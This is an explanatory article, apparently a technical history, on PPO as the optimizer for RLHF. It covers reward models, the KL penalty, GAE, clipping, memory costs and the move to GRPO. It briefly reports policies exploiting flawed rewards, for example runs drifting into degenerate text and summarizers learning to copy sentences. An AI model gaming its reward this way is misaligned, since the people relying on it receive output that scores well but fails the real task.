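# The rise and decline of PPO as the default optimizer for aligning language models

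## The training problem that needs an optimizer

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, a procedure for adjusting a system so that its actions earn more reward. OpenAI published it in 2017 and first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The company then used it to train language models on human judgments of their answers, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After ChatGPT came out in 2022, many groups that wanted the same result also started with PPO, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

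PPO did not remain the default. *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's release announcement for a widely used open-source training library, describes PPO as the first of several "centers of gravity". Direct preference optimization (DPO) came next, in 2023. It learns from a fixed set of paired responses without reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) followed in 2024. It keeps much of PPO but drops one of its large networks, and it became the usual choice for models that reason at length about mathematics and code. The full version of PPO remained in use in some settings, and in 2026 it returned for tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

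### From next-token prediction to a reward

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these probabilities,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make a huge body of existing text, most of it from the internet, as probable as possible. The result is good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, called the next-token objective misaligned with what users want, namely a model that follows their instructions helpfully and safely.

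The obvious fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT) and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) explained why this kind of imitation is limited. The loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a poor choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with strong ones. Finally, the model always continues human-written text in training but continues its own in use, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike any it trained on.

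OpenAI's researchers therefore asked people to judge responses as well as write them. They asked for comparisons because, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons proved almost as useful in experiments on synthetic tasks. A second network, the reward model, turns the comparisons into a number. It is usually a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single score $r_\psi(x,y)$ in place of token probabilities. If $y_w$ is the response a labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other, training minimizes

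$$\text{loss}(\psi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w)-r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two responses' scores into a predicted chance that a human prefers the higher-scoring response. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

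The labels are noisy. In the same project, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models did almost as well, predicting the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

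Reinforcement learning is the last stage of the pipeline. The model writes responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and a complete response sampled from it is a *rollout*. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

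### The objective and the optimizer

A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. A policy that maximizes the score and nothing else tends to leave that region and find responses that score well and read badly. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, typically the supervised fine-tuned model, and to charge the policy for moving away from this *reference model*:

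$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. A response that training has made ten times as probable therefore receives a penalty of $2.3\beta$, so $\beta$ determines how much reward the policy must gain to offset the change. Implementations usually place the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty over its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

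Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety in the responses. In their experiments on writing style, labelers judged only style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The formula defines a goal but not how to reach it. In one experiment in the same paper, the researchers replaced the human labelers with a sentiment classifier, so they knew the true reward exactly and could compute the best reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. They then plotted PPO's runs against that curve. The gap between PPO and the curve shows how far the *optimizer* falls short, regardless of whether the *objective* is a good one, which depends on whether a high sentiment score makes for good writing. The objective has a closed-form solution, which DPO later exploited. PPO, REINFORCE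 and GRPO are all optimizers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats the common online algorithms as ways to maximize the same reward that differ in how they estimate the value of a response and how they limit each update.

In practice, the goal and the method of training are harder to separate. Lambert notes that the KL penalty has become less common in training reasoning models and that many projects switch it off, so an old PPO run and a new GRPO run may differ in both. He also thinks the data matter most to whether training succeeds. A change of optimizer is therefore only one possible reason a new model is better than an old one.

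### The policy gradient and its noise

Supervised fine-tuning has a target text, and calculus gives the change in weights that makes it more probable. Reinforcement learning has no target. The weights affect the reward only through which responses the policy happens to sample, and a sampled token is a discrete choice with no slope to follow. The policy gradient gets around this. For a single prompt, let $R(x,y)$ be the reward with the KL charge already subtracted. Then

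$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. (The KL penalty inside $R$ also depends on the weights, but the extra term averages to zero.) The result is an average over the policy's own responses, so a trainer can estimate it by drawing some responses, finding for each the direction in weight space that makes it more probable, and stepping in that direction in proportion to its reward. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token contributes its own term. The estimate doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person or a program. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published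 in 1992, trains with this estimate and an optional correction for noise.

The noise is severe, as an example with two responses shows. Suppose the policy has one weight $\theta$ and gives response A with probability $\pi(A)=\sigma(\theta)$ and response B otherwise, so a higher $\theta$ favors A. At $\theta=0$, each response has a probability of one half. A earns a reward of 10 and B a reward of 8. The *baseline* in the last column is a number the trainer subtracts from the reward before multiplying, and here it is the expected reward, 9.

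| Sampled response | Reward | $\nabla\log\pi$ | Update without baseline | Update with baseline 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +0.5 | +5 | +0.5 |
| B | 8 | −0.5 | −4 | +0.5 |

Both methods give the same average update, +0.5, which is the true gradient. With the baseline, every sample gives exactly +0.5. Without it, half of the samples push $\theta$ the wrong way, because B's reward is positive and the rule reinforces any response with a positive reward. The standard deviation of a single update is then 4.5, nine times the true gradient, and it takes 81 samples for the standard error of the average to fall to 0.5. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, yet adding 100 to both rewards changes the updates without a baseline to +55 and −54.

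The subtraction is harmless on average because probabilities always sum to one. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The noise disappears completely only in this symmetrical case. If the policy already favored A nine to one, subtracting the expected reward would still leave some noise, and a real policy chooses among an astronomical number of responses.

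The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better a response turned out than expected. The baseline is an estimate of the expected reward. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reinforcement learning algorithms differ mainly in their choice of baseline. PPO trains a second large network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial response, whereas GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and averages their rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped loss, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

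### Where the responses and the rewards come from

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, so the trainer has to keep sampling as the policy changes. This is called *online* training, while *offline* training uses a fixed dataset. PPO and GRPO are online methods, and DPO in its original form is offline. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) isolated this difference by applying the same loss function to pairs of responses from the current policy and to pairs from a stored dataset.

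The responses come only approximately from the "current" policy. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, and after the first step the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. The older OpenAI papers also use "online" and "offline" in another sense. In Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al., the terms describe whether human labels keep arriving as the policy changes or come in large separate batches. Stiennon et al. moved to what they called the offline setting but still trained with PPO on fresh samples, which is online training in the present sense.

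Rewards also come from different sources. A learned reward model imitates human judgment, and a policy can exploit its errors. A *verifiable reward* comes from a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. In the simplest form, it is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) makes the usual argument that verifiable rewards avoid the over-optimization to which learned reward models are prone. But when every response to a hard problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

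### What it means to be the default

One can judge whether an algorithm is the default by what laboratories report using for the models they release, what training software offers first, or what new papers use as their starting point or baseline.

The laboratories' own reports should count most as evidence, but they are the hardest to obtain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the work after pretraining as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" and names no algorithm in its account of the training process. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that its reasoning models learn to reason "through reinforcement learning", which could describe any online method mentioned so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from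 58 the year before, though the questions had also been revised. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers that release their models' weights outscore the eight that do not in every domain, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30. Public knowledge of laboratory practice therefore comes mostly from the companies that choose to publish, and it may not hold for the rest.

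Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation lists GRPO first among online methods and labels PPO experimental. Hugging Face decides whether to move a method into the stable part of the library by weighing its number of users against the work of maintaining it, so the label partly reflects demand. In the company's own March 2026 comparison of libraries, LLaMA-Factory and torchtune still offered PPO as their only finished reinforcement learning method, and several others offered both PPO and GRPO.

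New papers heavily favor GRPO, at least where rewards are verifiable. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) observes that recent work mainly adjusts GRPO without changing its core. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) directly compares GRPO with PPO on automated fact-checking. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's main benchmark score was 48.0 and PPO's was 37.3, and the researchers made GRPO their default. The comparison covers only one task and two small models, and a paper's choice of baseline also depends on the compute available.

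The tests can give conflicting results, and experts writing in the same month can disagree. In July 2026, the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still described PPO as the principal algorithm for learning from human feedback, while *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) called GRPO and its variants "a new mainstream paradigm". They conflict partly because the survey's claim is about human preferences, whereas GRPO became known for its use on problems with answers that a program can check. An algorithm can be the default for one kind of reward and a minority choice for the other.

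## What PPO consists of when the policy is a language model

PPO, as OpenAI applied it to language models, has five parts: responses sampled from the current policy, a reward that includes the KL penalty, a critic whose predictions are turned into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a clipped loss, and several weight updates on each batch of responses. A trainer can keep, change or drop each part separately. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the clipped loss to make repeated updates on the same data safe. GAE dates from 2015, and Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, from earlier work by Jaques and others.

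Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarization experiment in the open and published their settings. One round of their training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 512 responses, and the software stores the probability that the policy gave each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. These numbers determine a reward for every token.
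3. The critic predicts the remaining reward from each partial response, and GAE combines the predictions and the rewards into one advantage per token.
4. The trainer takes four gradient steps on these 512 responses. Each step updates the policy with the clipped loss and the critic with a squared-error loss.
5. The trainer discards the responses and starts again with the updated policy.

The full run used a million responses, which makes about 1,950 rounds and 7,800 gradient steps.

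### A reward for every token

In robot control and games, a reward can arrive at every step. For a language model a step is one token, and only the last one receives the reward model's score. The KL penalty supplies the rewards for the other steps. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, token $t$ earns

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

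With $\beta=0.05$, a token that has a probability of 0.30 under the policy and 0.20 under the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.02. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model receives a small bonus. The logarithms for all the tokens in a response add up to $\log\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is the penalty in the overall objective, so applying it token by token doesn't change the objective. In one response that Huang and colleagues printed, the last token receives 4.50 from the reward model, and all the other rewards are KL penalties.

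The coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the policy drifts, but only imprecisely. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies from the same starting model against the same reward model. With $\beta$ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from the starting model, so halving $\beta$ increased the divergence fivefold. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at very different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most 2% at a time, to steer the divergence toward a target. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), most recent implementations have gone back to a fixed value.

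Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models failed in the way the KL penalty is meant to prevent, with KL divergences reaching about 50 and 85. Both runs had a higher total reward, even after the penalty was subtracted, yet a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some summaries included whole sentences with no spaces between the words. These runs failed because the reward was flawed, since PPO did optimize it successfully.

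The reward model also requires a complete response, because it is trained to produce a score only at the end-of-text token. A response that reaches the length limit without this token has no valid score. Implementations usually give it a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

A single baseline for the whole response, like the 9 in the two-response example, treats all its tokens alike. The critic, $V_\phi(x,y_{<t})$, predicts the reward still to come at each position, and each prediction serves as the baseline for that position. Like the reward model, the critic is usually a language model that outputs a single number. Its prediction doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to sample, so it is a valid baseline.

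The critic learns by regression. After each batch, the trainer adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and either the rewards that followed or an estimate of those rewards that includes the critic's own later predictions. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, which could already score a finished summary, and made the critic the same size as the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this size as typical. Huang and colleagues observed that a critic trained this way works much like a reward model that scores every token.

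Ziegler and colleagues had instead shared weights between the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two designs and found that separate networks achieved clearly higher reward. They attributed this to the critic's updates partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training when weights are shared. Separate networks need more memory, which later became a main complaint against PPO.

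GAE turns the critic's predictions into advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, built it from the one-step error

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,$$

where $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$ and the prediction after the last token is zero. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but OpenAI's language experiments set it to 1. The error $\delta_t$ is then the reward that token $t$ earned directly plus the change in the critic's prediction once the token was in place. The advantage adds up this error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per token:

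$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the observed reward that followed minus $V_t$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda=0$, only $\delta_t$ remains. Except at the last token, a token's advantage then depends on the critic's next prediction instead of the final score. Researchers call using later predictions in place of the observed reward *bootstrapping*.

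A four-token response shows the difference. It earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the KL penalty is set to zero for simplicity.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage with $\lambda=1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Advantage with $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.528 | 0.451 | 0.685 | 0.300 |
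| Advantage with $\lambda=0$ | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For the second token, $\lambda=1$ gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and $\lambda=0$ gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Training makes all four tokens more likely with $\lambda=1$, but with $\lambda=0$ it makes the second token less likely because the critic's prediction fell after that token.

The better setting depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the second token began a wrong turn in a calculation and the third corrected it. If the critic's prediction of 0.3 was accurate, $\lambda=0$ correctly discourages the second token after a single response, whereas $\lambda=1$ needs many responses in which the same wrong turn mostly ends in failure. But if the prediction was too low, $\lambda=0$ discourages a good token, and more samples won't help as long as the critic's prediction stays too low.

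The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. Schulman and colleagues showed in 2015 that $\lambda=1$ adds no bias, however poor the critic is, but leaves the variance high. They considered bias the worse problem because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. A discount below 1 introduces bias even when the critic is perfect, while a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong.

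The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the length of the response, because the observed final reward enters the first token's advantage with a weight of $\lambda^{T-1}$. OpenAI's summarization work used $\lambda=0.95$. In the four-token example, this gives a weight of 0.86, close to the result with $\lambda=1$. The weight falls to 0.09 for a 48-token summary, 0.006 for 100 tokens and less than $10^{-22}$ for 1,000 tokens. The training signal for the opening of a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

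DeepSeek, which developed GRPO, compared it with PPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close to GRPO with $\lambda$ at 1. The result covers only one model and one task, but the gap is in the direction expected from the weights. A later remedy, also used in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 as responses get longer.

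### The clipped loss and repeated updates

Sampling responses is expensive, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch, even though the policy changes after the first. PPO corrects for the change with the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability at the time of sampling,

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A trainer could maximize the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$. At the first step every ratio equals 1, and the gradient of this average is the ordinary policy gradient. In later steps the average has no natural stopping point: a token with a positive advantage contributes more the more probable it becomes, although the evidence for it is still the same single response. Schulman and colleagues therefore maximize

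$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearest limit. Their suggested value for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

The third token of the example has an advantage of 0.7 under $\lambda=1$. If the first steps on the batch have raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.27, the ratio is 1.35. The unclipped term is then 1.35 × 0.7 = 0.945, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The objective uses the smaller of the two, which is the clipped term. A small change in the weights doesn't change this term, so its gradient is zero and the token's advantage no longer raises its probability.

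The minimum in the formula makes the rule one-sided, as four cases show:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.945 | 0.84 | 0.84 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | raises the probability |
| −0.2 | 0.70 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.16 | none |
| −0.2 | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.27 | lowers the probability |

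The gradient vanishes only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. If it has moved the other way, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the shared weights, the gradient still pulls it back. Without the minimum, a token that had drifted out of range in the wrong direction would have no gradient of its own to bring it back. The clip removes the token's own push beyond a ratio of 1.2, but updates for other tokens can still raise the ratio past that point.

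The 2017 paper tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because the policy became much worse than random on one task. The best alternative to clipping, a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy, averaged 0.74. This penalty limits how far the policy moves in one round, whereas the one in the language-model reward limits its total distance from the reference model. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the experiment is weak evidence on how much clipping a large pretrained model needs.

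The clip's effect also depends on the number of updates per batch. In Huang and colleagues' setup, it can act only on the last three of the four steps, because all ratios equal 1 at the first. That is true only if the network gives the same probabilities twice, so they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, included the clip in its formula but took a single step per batch, so the clip had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 16 updates per batch of 8,192 responses, each on a different sixteenth of them. It set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so the clip acted only once a probability had grown more than elevenfold, and there was effectively no lower limit. DeepSeek still reported that a lower value removed the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

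PPO implementations include many details beyond the five parts, so two of them can train the same model differently. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 such details, some of them about preparing the data. Their version also rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it clips the critic's loss as well as the policy's.

### What the models cost in memory

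When the reward comes from a reward model, PPO uses four large networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the other two stay frozen. Lambert counts the same four in the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, where he calls PPO the most complex algorithm he covers.

A network in training needs much more memory than a frozen one. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper from Microsoft, counted 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight in 16-bit precision, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that the common Adam optimizer keeps. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. If all the networks have 7 billion parameters, the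 totals in gigabytes are:

| Setup | Policy | Critic | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| Without the critic | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| Without the critic, verifiable reward | 112 | – | 14 | – | 126 |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |

Dropping the critic reduces total memory use by 44%, four times as much as dropping both frozen models. Training then needs at least two 80 GB accelerators instead of at least four.

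Training needs more memory than this because it also stores intermediate results. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 GB for a model of 1.5 billion parameters with 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, or 8 GB if the software recomputes some of them. However, the four networks need not occupy the accelerators at the same time. Huang and colleagues kept the reference and reward models in ordinary computer memory when they trained their largest policy, and DeepSeek's software unloads each model once its phase of the round is over. A critic smaller than the policy would also reduce memory use. A large laboratory can pay for the extra hardware a critic requires, but a group with a handful of accelerators may be unable to train with one at all.

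### Two senses of "PPO"

People use the name "PPO" both for the full algorithm, with a critic, GAE and the clipped loss, and for the clipped loss alone, however the advantages are estimated. The 2017 paper supports both uses. It presents PPO as a "family" of methods and the clipped loss as its main proposal, and the formula for that loss works with any estimate of the advantage. The critic is part of the complete procedure, which the paper labels "Actor-Critic Style".

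GRPO counts as PPO only if the term means the clipped loss. It keeps the ratio and the clip but replaces the critic and GAE with an average over a group of responses. Lambert calls it "PPO-inspired". GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so the penalty doesn't enter the advantages. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for the move, which is that penalties in the reward accumulate over the tokens and may discourage long responses. A comparison between standard versions of PPO and GRPO therefore varies both the baseline and the treatment of the KL penalty.

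| Part | PPO in Huang and colleagues | GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy | yes | yes | yes |
| KL penalty | in the reward, $\beta=0.05$ | in the loss, $\beta=0.04$ | in the loss, $\beta=0.001$ |
| Source of the baseline | critic, with GAE at $\lambda=0.95$ | average of 64 responses | average of 16 responses |
| Clipping | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | in the formula, never active | $\varepsilon=10$ |
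| Updates per batch | 4 | 1 | 16 |

Even in the looser sense, "PPO" describes the formula in *DeepSeekMath* better than it describes the training run. The run made one update per batch, so the clipped loss gave the same gradient as the unclipped one, and the training amounted to REINFORCE with a group baseline, rescaled advantages and a KL penalty.

By 2026, "PPO" could refer to a method without the clipped loss. The runs that Wei and colleagues label "PPO" have a critic and GAE, but instead of clipping they use a mask that ignores any token whose probability ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. The GRPO runs in the same study use the same mask, so the "PPO" label refers to how the researchers computed the advantages. Wei and colleagues also write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after *DeepSeek-R1*. The decline of PPO was thus mainly a decline in the use of critics,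 since GRPO kept the clipped loss and was used to train reasoning models.

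## Why OpenAI used PPO for preference training, 2017 to 2022

PPO was already OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning algorithm when the company's researchers began training language models on human preferences, and they kept it in later projects. They did not choose it by testing several algorithms on text. In 2017, when they were working on robots and games, they gave some reasons for liking PPO. Other reasons are inferred from who worked on the projects and what code they used.

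### Learning from preferences before PPO

In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) described OpenAI's work on learning a reward from human comparisons. Schulman and colleagues posted the PPO paper the next month, on July 20.

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A network learned a reward from their choices while the policy trained to maximize that reward. The researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method with a critic and no clipping, for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. Like PPO, TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, but it needs a more complex calculation to find the update.

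"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) treats the choice of algorithm as unimportant, saying that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the domain will do once a network supplies the reward. It favors policy gradient methods only because the reward kept changing as new comparisons arrived, and these methods had already worked on such problems. The experiments used settings that worked well with ordinary rewards and adjusted only one of them, a bonus in TRPO for varied actions.

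Other groups had meanwhile applied reinforcement learning to text, mostly with automatic scores as the reward. Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE in 2015 to train translation and summarization models on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. Bahdanau and colleagues added a critic in 2016. When Ziegler and colleagues brought human preferences to language models in 2019, they cited Ranzato's paper and about a dozen others but did not explain why they chose PPO over REINFORCE.

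### From robots to GPT-2

When OpenAI announced PPO in 2017, it already called the algorithm its default "because of its ease of use and good performance". The announcement describes policy gradients as very sensitive to step size. Small steps make progress hopelessly slow, while large ones let noise overwhelm the signal or make performance collapse.

TRPO and ACER addressed the same problem. ACER did slightly better than PPO on Atari, but it needed far more code, including code to store old samples and correct for their age. TRPO was hard to use with a single network that served as both policy and critic. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes PPO as much simpler to implement than TRPO and apparently at least as good.

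OpenAI already had PPO code that could train a language model with few changes. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO2, a GPU version of PPO that OpenAI had released in 2017. PPO2 had been used to train agents to play Atari, where it ran about three times as fast as OpenAI's previous version. Ziegler and colleagues set the learning rate, the batch size, the discount and the number of passes over each batch, and left every other setting at its default.

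Each run sampled 2 million responses. For the writing-style tasks, PPO took four gradient steps on each batch of 1,024 responses, or about 7,800 steps in total. The reward models were trained on only 5,000 comparisons, with a labeler picking the best of four continuations of a book excerpt in each. Labelers then preferred the trained policy to the original model 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. They also preferred the sentiment policy 77% of the time to one trained on scores from a ready-made classifier of product reviews. Those two policies had different sources of reward but used the same optimizer.

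The experiment with the classifier as the true reward, run on a 124-million-parameter model, measured how well PPO optimized the reward. The best possible policy reweights the reference model's responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, the same formula from which the argument for DPO starts. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by this factor. After 2 million responses, the number used in the main experiments, the PPO policy's reward was still clearly lower than the best policy's at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

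PPO was therefore slow on this task but did not get stuck. The policies that labelers judged trained for the same number of responses, so they may well have stopped short of what their reward models allowed. The check used continuations of only 24 tokens, and at larger KL divergences the estimate would have needed too many samples. It also can't show whether another optimizer would have closed the gap sooner.

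The summarization experiments went wrong for a different reason. PPO worked, but the labels rewarded copying. Labelers preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers even slightly preferred the first three sentences of a post to the policy's summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

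### Better labels, the same optimizer

Stiennon and colleagues therefore changed how OpenAI collected the labels. They sent comparisons out in large batches, gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers kept PPO, now with a separate critic.

The result did much to establish the method. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO beat those that Reddit users had written for their own posts in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The PPO policies wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about 5 percentage points.

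The 18-point gap reflects better human data and a learned reward as well as PPO. The supervised model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the PPO policy also benefited from about 65,000 comparisons, most of them by labelers whom the researchers had trained. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fairer baseline would have used an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, but said that they could not collect them because of the time and cost. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

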